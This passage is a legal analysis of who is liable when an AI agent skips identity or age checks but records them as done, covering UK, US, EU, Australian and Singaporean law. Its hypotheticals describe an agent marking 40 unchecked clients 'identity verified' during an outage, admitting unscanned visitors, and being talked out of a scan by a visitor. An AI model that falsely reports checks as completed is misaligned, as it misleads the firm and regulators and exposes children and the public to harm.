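California's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, in force since January 2026, bars a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI from asserting that the AI autonomously caused the plaintiff's harm. The defendant can still raise any other affirmative defence and present evidence about causation, foreseeability or the fault of others.

A Californian formation firm could not defend itself by arguing that the agent acted on its own. It could still argue that nobody could have foreseen the failure, that the customers would have lost their money anyway, or that its supplier had disabled the error messages. Autonomy and foreseeability are hard to separate, because the claim that "the agent did something nobody could have predicted" involves both. A well-advised firm would presumably present it as a claim about foreseeability.

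The section probably matters most when a defendant argues that the agent acted independently and so broke the chain of causation. It does not create a duty to verify anyone, and a plaintiff still has to prove the rest of the claim. Since it applies to actions over harm to a plaintiff, it also helps little where 39 genuine clients went unchecked and nobody lost anything. Nor does it provide a way for a court to find that a company had knowledge when no human in the company did.

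### Breaches that need no guilty mind

A firm can breach many verification duties without knowing it. If the law requires the firm to check a client and no check happens, the breach is the firm's own omission, so a regulator doesn't need to attribute the agent's act to the firm.

The false record may itself breach data protection law. The UK GDPR requires personal information to be accurate, and the Data Protection Act 2018 defines "inaccurate" as "incorrect or misleading as to any matter of fact". The entry "identity verified" is arguably incorrect for all 40 clients, including the 39 whose identities are genuine. The ICO could still consider the firm's precautions when deciding how to respond.

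Other laws impose strict liability but allow a defence of proper care. The best-known English case on such a defence, *Tesco Supermarkets v Nattrass* (1971), involved a human who recorded a check he had not made. A Tesco shop advertised washing powder at a reduced price but had only full-price packets on the shelf. The shop's manager, who was responsible for checking the special offers, had not noticed the problem but wrote "all special offers OK" in his daily return.

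Tesco had a defence if the offence was due to "another person" and the company had taken all reasonable precautions. The House of Lords held that Tesco met both conditions. The manager of one shop among hundreds was not part of the company's "directing mind and will", so he counted as another person, and Tesco had a proper system for supervising its shops.

An AI agent is not a person, so a firm could not rely on the agent's failure under a defence that requires the failure of another person. It would have to blame a human or a company, or rely on another part of the defence, such as an accident beyond its control. A careful employer might then have better protection against a manager's false record than against an agent's. If a defence requires only that the firm took reasonable precautions, this difference disappears, and the question is whether the firm's alarms, sampling and review were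 reasonable.

### Whose knowledge counts as the company's

Some offences require a person to know that a statement is false or to be reckless about it. Some offences of filing false information with Companies House require knowledge, and others do not. When a company is charged with one that does, the court has to decide whose mind counts as the company's.

Under the traditional rule the Lords applied in *Tesco*, only the acts and knowledge of the directors and a few others who control the company count as the company's own. *Meridian Global Funds Management Asia v Securities Commission* (1995) loosened that rule. Two investment managers at Meridian used the company's money to buy a large stake in a listed New Zealand company. New Zealand law required anyone with such a stake to disclose it as soon as they knew, or ought to have known, that they held it. Meridian's board did not know about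 the purchase.

The Privy Council, then New Zealand's highest court, held that Meridian knew. Lord Hoffmann reasoned that a court must interpret the particular law to decide whose act or knowledge that law was meant to count as the company's. The disclosure rule was supposed to inform the market quickly. If only the board's knowledge counted, a company could avoid the duty by having its directors monitor its investment managers as little as possible. The knowledge of the manager with authority to make the purchase therefore counted as the company's.

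*Meridian* could help a prosecutor in the formation firm's case. The purpose of a verification law would suffer in the same way if a firm could put a junior employee in charge of checks and keep its directors ignorant, so a court could well treat the knowledge of whoever ran verification as the firm's. Parliament has also widened the traditional rule for economic crimes such as fraud. Under the Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023, a company is guilty if a senior manager commits such an offence while acting within the scope of their authority.

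But the investment managers in *Meridian* did know about the purchase. Under both Lord Hoffmann's method and the 2023 Act, a court chooses among people who have some knowledge. If the manager honestly believed that the agent had checked all 40 clients, there is no guilty knowledge to attribute to the firm.

A prosecutor might argue that the agent took the investment managers' place, since the firm had given it the job and its log contained the words "service unavailable". This would extend *Meridian* a long way, because the court would have to treat the agent as capable of knowledge and a line of text as something it knew. The court might do so more readily where the law also covers what a person "ought to know", as New Zealand's disclosure rule does, but there the prosecutor could simply argue that the manager should have read the log.

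### Deliberate ignorance and recklessness

A person who deliberately avoids learning a fact may be treated as knowing it. In *The Star Sea* (2001), a marine insurance case, the House of Lords required that the person suspect specific facts and deliberately decide not to confirm them. The US Supreme Court set a similar test in *Global-Tech v SEB* (2011), holding that a defendant is wilfully blind only if it believes a fact is highly probable and takes deliberate steps to avoid learning of it. The manufacturer in that case had copied a competitor's deep fryer and then asked a lawyer to check for patents without telling him about the copying.

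A manager who saw the outage notice, guessed what the agent had done and approved the batch without opening a file would meet both tests. It would be harder to show that a manager met either test if they knew only that AI agents sometimes make false reports, because general awareness of that risk does not amount to a suspicion about these 40 clients.

Recklessness is easier to prove. Under English criminal law, it generally means being aware of a risk and unreasonably taking it. A manager who knew the agent had invented results before and still approved its next batch unread might be reckless about whether that batch was true. Carelessness alone is not enough, so a manager who had never considered that the results might be false would not be reckless.

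Deceit, the civil wrong of fraudulent misstatement, has a similar limit. Since *Derry v Peek* (1889), an honest belief has been a defence even if unreasonable. The taskforce would allow deceit claims about AI only if the developer or user intended the false output, or was reckless about its truth, and also intended somebody to believe it. A&O Shearman add that a human need not have reviewed the particular statement, so long as humans were sufficiently involved in the parameters, objectives or deployment of the AI's communications. A director who told the agent to mark everyone as verified by five o'clock could therefore be liable for 40 statements they never read.

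### Knowledge spread across several people

Suppose an engineer at the formation firm knew that the reading service was down but did not know that any clients were waiting. The manager knew that the agent had marked 40 clients as verified that afternoon but had not heard about the outage. Together they knew enough to see that the entries were false.

An American court might add together what a company's employees each know. In *United States v Bank of New England* (1987), a customer repeatedly withdrew more than $10,000 in cash by presenting several cheques at once, each for less than that amount. The bank did not file the reports that federal law required. The trial judge told the jury that if different employees each knew part of the reporting requirement, the bank knew all of it. The federal appeals court in Boston upheld the bank's conviction, reasoning that a large company should not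 escape liability by dividing up its work.

Other American courts have been wary of this "collective knowledge" doctrine. In 2010 the federal appeals court in Washington refused to use it to prove that a government contractor knowingly made false claims. The Boston court also pointed to evidence that the bank was flagrantly indifferent to its duties, so the case may support the doctrine less strongly than the judge's instruction suggests.

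English courts have generally refused to find dishonesty by combining one innocent person's statement with another innocent person's knowledge. In *Armstrong v Strain*, from the early 1950s, an estate agent recommended a bungalow without knowing about its subsidence. The owner knew about the subsidence but didn't know what the agent had said. The buyers' fraud claim failed because neither man had been dishonest.

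Even the American doctrine may not cover the hardest case, in which the error message was in the log but no employee had seen any part of the problem. The Boston jury added up what people knew. To cover this case, a court would have to count information on the firm's computers as the firm's knowledge, which could make a company "know" millions of things that nobody there has read.

### Looking to the person who programmed it

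A court in Singapore instead looked at what the programmer knew. In 2017, an error at Quoine, a cryptocurrency exchange, left its market with almost no normal prices. A trading program belonging to the company B2C2 then sold ether for bitcoin at about 250 times the usual rate. Quoine cancelled the trades. When B2C2 sued, Quoine argued that the contracts were void because the buyers had made a mistake about the price and B2C2 had known it. But software had made the trades on both sides, and no human at B2C2 had known about them at the time.

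In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), a majority of Singapore's Court of Appeal held that the relevant state of mind was the programmer's, from the time he wrote the program until the contracts were formed. He had included the extreme price as a precaution and had not foreseen trades that depended on someone else's mistake, so Quoine lost. Lord Mance, dissenting, would have asked what an honest and reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades. That test would have made it much harder to benefit from an obvious error that no person had noticed at the time.

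The majority's approach works well for software that follows written steps. If a programmer had written "if the reading service fails, set the status to verified", the false entries would follow directly from the programmer's choice. The trial judge stressed that B2C2's program was deterministic, meaning it always gave the same output for the same input. He added that different considerations might apply to AI with what he called a mind of its own.

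It is unclear who the programmer of a modern agent is. One company trained the model, another built the scaffolding, and the formation firm wrote the instructions. Probably none of them chose what would happen to 40 files during an outage. A court could examine the firm's instructions for evidence of knowledge, and an instruction to clear the queue whatever happened would be good evidence. If the instructions prohibited verification without a valid match, the approach in *Quoine* would suggest that the firm did not know. However, an English criminal court would be free to ignore *Quoine* because it concerned mistake in contract.

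### Failure to prevent fraud

Since 1 September 2025, a large organisation commits an offence under the 2023 Act if a person associated with it commits fraud intending to benefit the organisation or its clients. Prosecutors do not have to show that any director or senior manager knew of the fraud. The organisation has a defence if it had reasonable procedures to prevent fraud, or if it was reasonable to have none.

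The offence applies only to organisations that meet two of three conditions: more than 250 employees, turnover above £36 million and assets above £18 million. Many formation firms are probably too small. If this one is large enough, could its AI agent trigger the offence?

Software almost certainly could not be an associate under the Act. The Act defines an associate as a person, such as an employee, an agent, a subsidiary or someone else who performs services for the organisation. "Agent" here has its legal meaning of a person who acts for another, so calling the software an agent does not bring it within the definition. The associate must also have committed one of the listed fraud offences. Most of these require dishonesty, so a court would usually have to find that the software was dishonest before considering whether the firm had failed to prevent the fraud.

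Under the Fraud Act 2006, a person can make a false representation by submitting it to a machine, with or without human intervention. An impostor can therefore commit fraud by sending a false passport to an AI agent. The Act has no equivalent provision for a false representation that originates in a machine.

The offence could still apply if a human used the agent dishonestly. An employee might tell it to pass every client, knowing that the firm would then tell Companies House that the checks were done and collect its fees. The employee is an associated person, and the agent would be the means of the fraud. A supplier might also count as an associated person, because it performs services for the firm. But a supplier that faked passes to protect its own fees would more likely be defrauding the firm than acting for its benefit. The impostor is a client who performs no services for the firm,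 so their fraud would not trigger the offence.

### Does existing law leave a gap?

The taskforce maintains that English law can generally deal with harm from AI without a new liability regime. David McIlwaine of Pinsent Masons says its statement rejects the idea that AI "has created a legal vacuum". On this view, people always decide beforehand whether to use an agent, how to test it and who should watch it, and a court can examine those decisions as it would a decision to install a machine. If nobody can reconstruct the agent's reasoning, the court can draw inferences against a firm that failed to keep records.

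Critics reply that all of this depends on finding fault. The taskforce accepts that where there is no fault and no contract, the risk of harm generally "lies where it falls", so the victim bears the loss. An article in the American magazine Noema makes a similar complaint about American negligence law, arguing that AI developers are liable only if they failed to adopt well-established precautions that would have prevented the injury.

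Defenders of existing law can answer that this has always been true of accidents. The law does not compensate every loss, and it is not obvious that a firm should be punished if it took every reasonable precaution. They can add that where the duty to check is strict, a regulator can still penalise a missing check without proving fault.

This is a good answer on penalties, but it does not address the effect of replacing people. When a clerk negligently skips a check and a victim has a valid claim, even a blameless employer has to pay, whereas if an agent skips it, the victim has to find negligence elsewhere in the firm or its suppliers. A firm can therefore reduce its civil liability by replacing the clerk with an agent that makes the same mistake. It may also escape an offence that requires knowledge, because a clerk who stamps an unread file knows it is unread. This second advantage is smaller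 than it looks, since under the rule in *Tesco* the company often escaped liability for what its clerks knew.

The gap is fairly narrow for now, because firms that leave agents unsupervised are usually careless by any standard. It could widen as good controls become common and the remaining failures become harder to blame on anyone. Legislators could close the gap by making firms liable for an agent's conduct as they would be for an employee's, which is roughly how the CMA already interprets consumer law. Making agents legal persons would be more drastic. HSF Kramer's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce consults on draft legal statement* notes that the Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, has raised that possibility for some AI systems. But an agent with no money could not compensate anyone unless the law also required somebody to fund it.

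Parliament has closed a similar gap for self-driving vehicles, but no equivalent statute covers software that verifies identities. According to a policy brief from interface, a European think tank, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 protects the person in the driving seat from criminal liability for the way a vehicle drives itself and moves responsibility to the company behind the system. A 2018 Act requires the insurer of a self-driving vehicle to compensate people the vehicle injures, and they do not have to prove that anyone was negligent.

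## Age checks under online safety law

Parliament wrote no special rule for AI agents that check ages, and one is hardly needed, because the Online Safety Act 2023 places the age duty on whoever provides the website. Ofcom can find a breach without asking what anyone at the company knew. The formation firm's best argument, that no human knew the entries were false, would not prevent a finding of breach against a website, though it might reduce the fine.

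### Which websites must check

The Act contains two duties to check ages for pornography. Section 81, in Part 5, has required services that publish their own pornography to check ages since 17 January 2025. Inforrm's *Age checks* explains that Part 3 applies to services where users upload or generate the material. The matching duty in section 12 took effect on 25 July 2025.

Foreign companies have the same duties if they target UK users or have a significant number of them. That number can be small. In its *Confirmation Decision* (2026) on First Time Videos, an American company with two sites, Ofcom considered the sites' UK audiences significant at an estimated range of about 1,700 to 17,700 people a month.

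Section 81 requires a provider to check ages well enough that children are "not normally able" to see its pornography. Both the kind of method and the way the provider uses it must be highly effective at determining whether a particular user is a child. An AI agent is most likely to cause a breach of the requirement on use. A provider that has bought an excellent face-scanning tool is not using it effectively if its agent does not run it.

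Section 12 first imposes a less strict duty to operate proportionate systems designed to keep children away from harmful content, but for pornography it also requires age checks that meet the same "highly effective" standard.

### Ofcom's four criteria

Ofcom's guidance, published the day before section 81 took effect, sets four criteria for a highly effective check. Technical accuracy is how well the method determines age in test conditions. Robustness is how well it works in real use, when the light is poor or a child is trying to fool it. Reliability means the results are reproducible and come from trustworthy evidence. Fairness means avoiding bias, such as a face scan misjudging the ages of people with darker skin more often. Ofcom set no minimum score for any of the four.

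The guidance also lists methods that are capable of meeting the standard:

- confirmation of age by the user's bank (open banking)
- matching the user to photo identification
- facial age estimation
- checks by the user's mobile network
- credit card checks
- estimates based on the use of an email address
- digital identity services

Ofcom rules out a user's own statement of age, contract terms that bar children, and payment methods open to under-18s, such as debit cards.

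The provider must be able to demonstrate that the whole process is highly effective, so choosing a listed method is not enough. If an agent sometimes passed visitors without running the face scan, the scan's laboratory accuracy would be unchanged, but the site would have a robustness problem. It would also have a reliability problem, because no evidence would support the ages it recorded for those visitors.

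A Part 5 provider must also keep a written record of its methods and how it uses them, and publish a summary. The Act does not require an entry for each visitor. But if the provider writes in the record that every visitor has a face scan and the agent skips some, the record is wrong about how the site uses its method. Ofcom could perhaps treat that as a second breach. It found First Time Videos in breach of the record-keeping duty after failing to find any written record on the company's sites.

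### When another company runs the check

Many websites buy age checks from specialist vendors. The duties in sections 12 and 81 stay with the website's provider, so a vendor's failure can put the provider in breach. Whether the provider can recover its losses from the vendor depends on their contract, which a later section covers.

On 23 September 2026, Ofcom announced an investigation into Aylo, the company behind Pornhub, that may show how far a site can rely on an age check done elsewhere. Burt (2026), in *Aylo's device-level age checks may not meet 'highly-effective' bar*, reports that the investigation concerns whether Aylo's device-level checks are highly effective. In these checks, the user's phone or computer establishes the user's age, and the website accepts the result but may never see the evidence.

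Utah's App Store Accountability Act, passed in 2025, requires app stores to establish each user's age category and pass it to app developers. Unlike the British duties, it gives a developer a defence if the category turns out to be wrong, provided the developer relied on it in good faith and met its other duties. The defence would not help a developer whose own agent recorded "adult" without consulting the app store, because the developer would have had no category from the store to rely on.

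### Fines to December 2026

Ofcom can fine a provider up to £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. Qualifying revenue is only what the provider earns in connection with the regulated service. Senior managers can also be prosecuted personally, which a later section covers. Ofcom opened its enforcement programme in January 2025 (Ofcom, *Enforcement Programme to protect children from encountering pornographic content*, 2025). Its fines so far have been well below the maximum.

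| Provider | Date of fine | Period of breach | Fine for age checks | Fine over information request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AVS Group | 3 December 2025 | 25 July to at least 25 November 2025 | £1,000,000 | £50,000 |
| Kick Online Entertainment | 12 February 2026 | 25 July to 29 December 2025 | £800,000 | £30,000 |
| 8579 LLC | 23 February 2026 | 25 July to at least 19 November 2025, on most of its sites | £1,350,000 | £50,000 |
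| Youngtek Solutions | 27 May 2026 | 25 July to 22 September 2025 | £500,000 | £100,000 |
| First Time Videos | 19 June 2026 | 17 January 2025 to at least 15 June 2026 | £80,000 | None |
| Provider of fapello.com | 9 July 2026 | Not announced | £600,000 | £30,000 |
| Provider of Xgroovy | 4 September 2026 | July to November 2025 | £700,000 | £30,000 |

The table leaves out some smaller and more recent fines. In November 2025, Ofcom fined the provider of a "nudification" site, which makes fake nude images of people, £50,000 for having no age checks. A year later it fined four more companies a total of £875,000 (Ferguson, 2026, *Ofcom issues a further £875,000 of fines to four porn companies*). Digital Policy Alert, which tracks regulation, dates these fines to 27 November 2026. It lists totals of £285,000 for the provider of Porntrex (£250,000 of it for one of two breaches), £430,000 for Web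 Prime and £70,000 for Cyberitic, which would leave £90,000 for the fourth company.

The size of a fine depends on more than the length of the breach. Ofcom fined Youngtek, which runs four sites, £500,000 for a breach of about two months, but fined First Time Videos much less for one of 17 months. Ofcom takes a provider's size and turnover into account. The number of sites and whether the breach is continuing also seem to matter. Inforrm notes that Kick's case concerned one main site, which had a suitable check before the final decision. 8579 LLC had several sites, and one was still in breach when Ofcom fined the company. GMX (2026) reported that the company had until 5pm that day to fix the breach or face a further £1,000 a day.

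In the First Time Videos decision, Ofcom also considered culpability, which includes whether senior managers knew or ought to have known about the breach. A website could most usefully argue at this point that its agent had hidden the problem, but the argument would be weaker if managers had never looked at the agent's logs, because "ought to have known" covers what a competent manager would have found. Ofcom also wants a fine to remove any financial gain from the breach, and a site that admits visitors without a check may keep customers that a compliant rival loses.

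Prompt correction can avoid a fine. Katten's *What's that coming over the hill* reports that Ofcom closed its case against Score Internet Group without a penalty after the company introduced age checks, even though it had missed the January 2025 deadline. Prompt correction does not guarantee this outcome, as Youngtek's fine shows.

Collecting fines has been much harder than imposing them. *Online Safety Act* (Griffiths, 2026), a letter from Ofcom's online safety director to a House of Lords committee, gives figures for all fines under the Act, not just those for age checks. By 6 October 2026, Ofcom had imposed 31 fines on 11 providers, totalling more than £7 million. Two providers had paid their fines, which totalled £135,000. Most of the companies were overseas, and some had structured themselves to avoid enforcement.

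Even so, some providers that were slow to pay changed their sites. Ofcom's *Investigation into AVS Group Ltd’s compliance with the duty to prevent children* (2025) records that AVS introduced suitable checks on all 18 sites after the decision. The extra penalty of £1,000 a day for continuing to lack them stopped at £8,000. In March 2026 AVS still had not paid the £1 million fine. Ofcom can ask a court to make payment companies or internet providers cut off a site that remains in breach, but not for an unpaid fine alone. This may help to explain why AVS fixed its sites first.

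### No check, or a check that tested little

Most of these cases were simple because the sites had no age checks at all. AVS is more relevant to AI agents because it had what it called age verification. Ofcom found that some AVS sites had no check and that others asked visitors to upload a photograph but had no "liveness detection", which confirms that an image comes from a person in front of the camera and not from an existing photo, screenshot or video (European Audiovisual Observatory, 2026). Without it, a child could upload a picture of any adult. Ofcom concluded that the method was not capable of being highly effective.

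AVS's software did not establish that the face it assessed belonged to the visitor. Its "over 18" results were therefore weak evidence of the visitor's age, even though it may have estimated the age of every face quite accurately. Under the definition used here, these checks were unperformed because they did not test what they were meant to test.

First Time Videos used two weak systems in turn. At first, visitors only had to select "enter" on a page that warned under-18s to stay out. The Act expressly provides that a bare statement of age is neither age verification nor age estimation, so in law the company had no age check. By August 2025 it had put its videos behind a paywall, but in January 2026 its lawyer confirmed to Ofcom that customers could pay by debit card. Children can hold debit cards, so a 15-year-old could have paid with their own card without deceiving anyone.

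Ofcom accepted that the paywall was a step towards compliance and might have reduced the harm slightly, but it still found a single breach lasting from January 2025 to at least June 2026. A weak age check can therefore affect the size of the fine without ending the breach.

Ofcom is now examining sites that have gone further than this, and in July 2026 it opened a case against Bit Hive, the provider of eporner.com, because one of its age-check methods might not be highly effective. But in every case that has led to a fine, the weakness was part of how the site dealt with visitors generally, and Ofcom could test it by visiting the site or asking how it worked. No published decision seems to concern a site whose method was sound but whose software sometimes failed to run it.

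### Australia's reasonable steps

Under Australia's law on social media accounts, liability depends mainly on the precautions the platform took. Since 10 December 2025, platforms such as Instagram, TikTok and YouTube have had to take "reasonable steps" to prevent children under 16 from having accounts. A court can impose a penalty of up to A$49.5 million. The duty falls on the platform, as in Britain, and hiring another company to check ages does not remove it.

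Guidance published in September 2025 by the regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, allows platforms to check age using identity documents, facial age estimates or inferences from how someone uses an account. The Commissioner does not prescribe a technology or expect platforms to verify every user's age, but encourages them to combine methods so that a doubtful result leads to a stronger check. A user's own statement of age is not enough by itself. The law prevents a platform from making government identification the only option.

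Platforms are also expected to find existing under-age accounts, deal with attempts to evade the rules, give people a way to challenge a wrong decision and keep measuring whether their systems work. Measurement is probably the most important of these for a platform that uses an AI agent. If the platform never measured how often the agent skipped a check, it would struggle to argue that its steps were reasonable, even if the check itself was good.

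In January 2026, the Australian government announced that platforms had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts. The figure suggests the law had an immediate effect, but it is a poor measure of how well the age checks worked, because one child may have had several accounts and it does not include children whom the platforms mistook for adults. The Commissioner has said that the regulator looks for systemic failures, not individual accounts that the checks miss.

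### An agent that skips the age estimate

Suppose an adult website publishes its own videos and uses an AI agent to check visitors' ages. The agent is supposed to send a live image of each visitor to an outside face-scanning service and admit those the service estimates to be clearly adult. The site has 10,000 visitors a day. One evening the service fails for an hour, and the agent records 400 visitors as adults without getting an estimate. Thirty of them are children. An alarm alerts staff, who close the site until the service is working again.

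Under section 81, the site used no age assurance on those 400 people, and 30 children could watch its videos. Its good alarm does not change either fact. The provider's best argument would be that children were not "normally" able to watch, because it checked the other 9,600 visitors that day and the service had perhaps not failed before. That argument is reasonable for a failure lasting a single hour. Ofcom could answer that no pornography should be accessible until a check is complete, so the site should have stayed closed to anyone the service had not scanned.

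The argument is much weaker if the agent skips checks regularly. If it skips 4% of them at random and each attempt is independent, a child whom the face scan would always refuse has about an even chance of getting in within 17 attempts (1 − 0.96¹⁷ ≈ 0.50). It would be hard to argue that such a child was not normally able to see the videos, even though the site checked 96% of its visitors correctly.

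Suppose a social media platform in Australia has the same agent and outage, and 400 people open accounts without an age estimate. The regulator would ask whether the platform had tested the agent and set up an alarm, and how quickly the platform responded. If staff noticed within the hour, checked the 400 new users and closed the children's accounts, the platform probably took reasonable steps. It can also correct much of the failure afterwards because the duty concerns children having accounts, whereas the British site cannot undo what a child has already watched.

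A provider might also meet the British standard but fail the Australian one. If it never tests its agent and has no alarm, but the agent happens to run every check, it would meet Britain's main age duty for as long as that continued, because children would not normally be able to get in. The Australian regulator could argue that the provider was already in breach, because relying on luck is not a reasonable step. In practice, the problem would probably be hard to notice before something went wrong.

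If the agent skipped every check for three months and nobody reviewed its work, the provider would almost certainly breach both laws. It would make little difference if all the visitors turned out to be adults. Ofcom fined First Time Videos because children were able to watch its videos, without identifying any child who had. An Australian regulator could likewise find that a platform with no working check had not taken reasonable steps.

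An agent might also accept weaker evidence in place of the face scan. If a visitor says their camera is broken and gives their age as 34, a helpful agent may record "adult, confirmed by user". The entry would look like the result of a check, but in Britain it has no more legal value than First Time Videos' "enter" button. In Australia, the visitor's statement could count as evidence, but only alongside other evidence.

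### When a child gets round a genuine check

Children can also get past checks that are actually performed. They can have an older brother show his face, borrow his bank card, or use a virtual private network (VPN) to appear to be in a country where the site does not check ages. A provider might therefore argue that skipping a check makes little difference, because a determined child would have got in anyway.

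The objection has some force as an argument about harm, since a few of the 30 children in the example might have found another way in. But it doesn't account for children who would have given up at the face scan or who came across the site by accident. The Act also does not require a check that nobody can get around, and one that stops most children is valuable even if some know how to use a VPN.

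Ofcom's treatment of blocked sites shows that it does not regard every possible evasion as a breach. The provider of fapello.com blocked visitors with UK internet addresses, and the provider of Xgroovy did the same after introducing an age check. Visitors can get round such a block with a VPN, yet Ofcom described Xgroovy as "no longer directly available to people in the UK". Griffiths's letter to the Lords committee gives blocking UK users as an example of how a service can stop being in breach.

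But a site cannot blame the child for exploiting an obvious weakness. Ofcom held AVS responsible because a child could easily have tricked its check by uploading an adult's photograph. Slaughter and May conclude that age checks must not be easy to circumvent. In its guidance, Ofcom asks providers to deal with evasion methods that children can easily access and can reasonably be expected to use. Australia takes a similar approach in its guidance and expects platforms to look for signs of VPN use. In both countries, then, the regulator has to judge how foreseeable the trick was and what the provider did about it.

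If the agent never ran the check, the child had nothing to circumvent, and the regulator does not need to decide how good the face-scanning service was. The case is harder if a visitor persuades the agent to skip the scan, which resembles circumvention because the visitor did something to get past the check. However, the provider chose to let software that a visitor could persuade decide whether to run the scan, and a regulator could reasonably treat that as a foreseeable weakness, much like AVS's missing liveness test.

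To claim that a child circumvented its age check, a provider would need evidence from outside the agent that the check took place, such as a receipt from the face-scanning service. The provider can keep the receipt without keeping the image. This matters because section 81 also requires the provider to record how it took users' privacy into account when choosing its method.

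## Customer identity checks under money-laundering law

An age check establishes one fact about a visitor, who can otherwise stay anonymous. Under money-laundering law, a bank or a company-formation firm must find out who its customers are, who controls them and what they want from the firm, and then keep monitoring them. An AI agent doing these checks can therefore miss more steps. The law also has rules on when a firm may use somebody else's check.

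### The steps of customer due diligence

*The Money Laundering, Terrorist Financing and Transfer of Funds Regulations 2017* (the 2017 Regulations) set out the British steps for banks, casinos, estate agents, accountants and company-formation firms, among others. Regulation 27 requires customer due diligence when a firm starts a business relationship, suspects money laundering or doubts documents it obtained earlier. It also requires due diligence for large one-off transactions. For most businesses, the threshold has been £12,000 or more since June 2026.

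Regulation 28 requires the firm to identify the customer by finding out who they claim to be, and then to verify that claim against documents or information from a reliable source that is independent of the customer. A passport counts as independent even if the customer supplies it, because an official body issued it. An electronic identity service can also count if it is secure from fraud and gives enough assurance that the person is who they claim to be. An agent that copies a name from an application form into the customer's file has identified the customer but has not verified their identity.

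If the customer is a company, the firm must also identify its beneficial owner, the individual who ultimately owns or controls it, and take reasonable measures to verify that person's identity. The firm must check the official register of owners but cannot rely on it alone, so an agent that searched only the register would not have completed this step. A firm may treat a senior manager as the owner only after it has "exhausted all possible means" of finding the real one, and it must record everything it tried. An agent could easily break that rule by writing "no owner found" after a single search.

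The firm also assesses the purpose of the relationship and the risk of money laundering, which determines how much checking it does. It must find out whether the customer is a "politically exposed person", such as a government minister, because these customers need extra checks. It screens names against sanctions lists, since separate laws restrict dealings with the people on them. After taking a customer on, the firm monitors their transactions and keeps its information up to date.

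If a firm cannot complete the checks, regulation 31 forbids it to take the customer on. The firm must also end any existing relationship and consider whether it has to report a suspicion. The law therefore requires a client to wait while the document-reading service is down, even if nobody told the agent this.

### Reliance and outsourcing

The Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body, sets the international standards that national money-laundering laws follow. Its Recommendation 17 covers reliance, in which a firm accepts another regulated firm's check on a customer. The other firm usually has its own relationship with the customer and follows its own procedures. For example, an investment platform might accept a check by the customer's accountant. The firm that relies on the check keeps ultimate responsibility for it. Recommendation 17 does not cover outsourcing, in which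 a service provider carries out the firm's procedures under the firm's control.

Under regulation 39 of the UK's 2017 Money Laundering Regulations, a firm can rely on another business to carry out customer checks if that business is covered by the regulations, or is a foreign one with equivalent duties and supervision. The firm must immediately obtain the information about the customer and have an arrangement to get copies of the identity evidence on request. Even then, it "remains liable for any failure" to carry out the checks. HMRC, the tax authority, which supervises many company-formation firms, interprets the rule the same way in *Reliance arrangements*, its guidance for inspectors. A firm cannot rely on another business for ongoing monitoring, which it must do itself or outsource.

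Regulation 39 lets a firm use an agent or an outsourcing provider if the arrangement between them leaves the firm liable. "Agent" is again used in its legal sense and does not mean software. HMRC's page on *Regulation 39* treats this arrangement as separate from reliance. Customer due diligence is therefore a non-delegable duty under either arrangement.

Reliance and outsourcing differ more in their rules on evidence. A firm that others rely on must keep its records for five years after its relationship with the customer ends, and must hand them over immediately when asked. Regulation 40 does not extend this duty to outsourcing providers, so a firm that wants its supplier's logs must secure the right to them by contract.

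If a bank had relied on the formation firm's check to open an account for one of the 40 clients, the bank would also have failed to verify that client, because the check never happened, and both firms would have been in breach. If the bank had asked for the evidence, it would have received a passport image with no reply from the reading service, which might have exposed the problem.

### The EU rules from July 2027

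Regulation (EU) 2024/1624 will apply to most regulated businesses from 10 July 2027. According to its recitals, the new rules will apply directly because member states had implemented the earlier ones inconsistently.

Article 18, as reproduced in Springlex's *Article 18 Outsourcing* (2024), requires a firm to notify its supervisor before an outside provider starts work, and treats the provider as part of the firm. The firm remains "fully liable" for whatever the provider does or fails to do (Better Regulation, *Article 18 Outsourcing*). It must also be able to show its supervisor that it understands how the provider carries out each task, which could be difficult if it knows only that the provider uses AI.

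Projective Group, a consultancy, lists approving internal policies and deciding a client's risk profile among the tasks a firm cannot outsource. Article 18 also reserves the decision to accept a client for the firm itself. It does not reserve identity verification, so a provider's agent could check passports.

Article 76 covers automated decisions, including those that involve AI, and also applies to a firm's own systems. A decision to accept or refuse a customer, or to increase or reduce the checks on them, needs "meaningful human intervention" to ensure it is accurate and appropriate. The customer can ask for an explanation and challenge the decision.

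Accepting a client because of an "identity verified" entry is one of these decisions, though the entry itself is not. An EU firm in the formation firm's position would therefore need a human to intervene before it accepted 40 clients because of false entries. A manager who could see only the word "verified" could not ensure that the decision was accurate.

Under Articles 48 to 50, a firm that relies on another firm's check also stays responsible. The EU's new anti-money-laundering authority still has to issue guidelines on how firms should monitor outsourcing providers and divide responsibilities with them. Arendt's *Regulation on the prevention of the use of the financial system* gives the deadline as 10 July 2027, the day the Regulation starts to apply. Firms may therefore have to sign contracts for AI agents before there is guidance on whether such contracts count as outsourcing.

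### The American standard of reasonable belief

eCFR's *Customer identification program requirements for banks* (31 CFR 1020.220) imposes a more flexible duty on American banks. A bank needs written, risk-based procedures that enable it to "form a reasonable belief that it knows the true identity of each customer". It must normally collect a customer's name, date of birth, address and identification number before opening an account, but it can verify these details within a reasonable time afterwards.

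An unperformed check is easier to defend under the American standard than under the British one, which requires a firm to have verified the client from an independent source. An American bank could argue that its procedures normally produced a reasonable belief about customers' identities, and that it had reasonably trusted its own records about the customers its agent missed. This would be convincing only if the bank had grounds for that trust, such as regular tests of the agent. The bank also has to implement its procedures, so a well-written manual would not be enough. But examiners have some room for tolerance, because under the examination manual of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, a bank supervisor, minor weaknesses and technical violations do not by themselves show that a bank's programme is inadequate (FDIC (2024)).

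The American approach to reliance is further from the British one. A bank may rely on another financial institution on three conditions:

- the reliance is reasonable in the circumstances
- the other institution has to run an anti-money-laundering programme and has a federal regulator
- the other institution contracts to certify each year that it has implemented its programme and will perform the checks

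The release from liability appears in the preamble that the Treasury and the banking agencies published with the rule in 2003, not in the rule's text. Under the preamble, a bank that meets the conditions is not responsible if the other institution fails to do the work. If the other institution's AI agent never checked a customer, an American bank that had reasonably relied on that institution would be protected, while a British bank would be in breach and would need a defence. The release does not cover outsourcing, so an American bank remains responsible for its contractors' failures.

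### Proposed American changes in 2026

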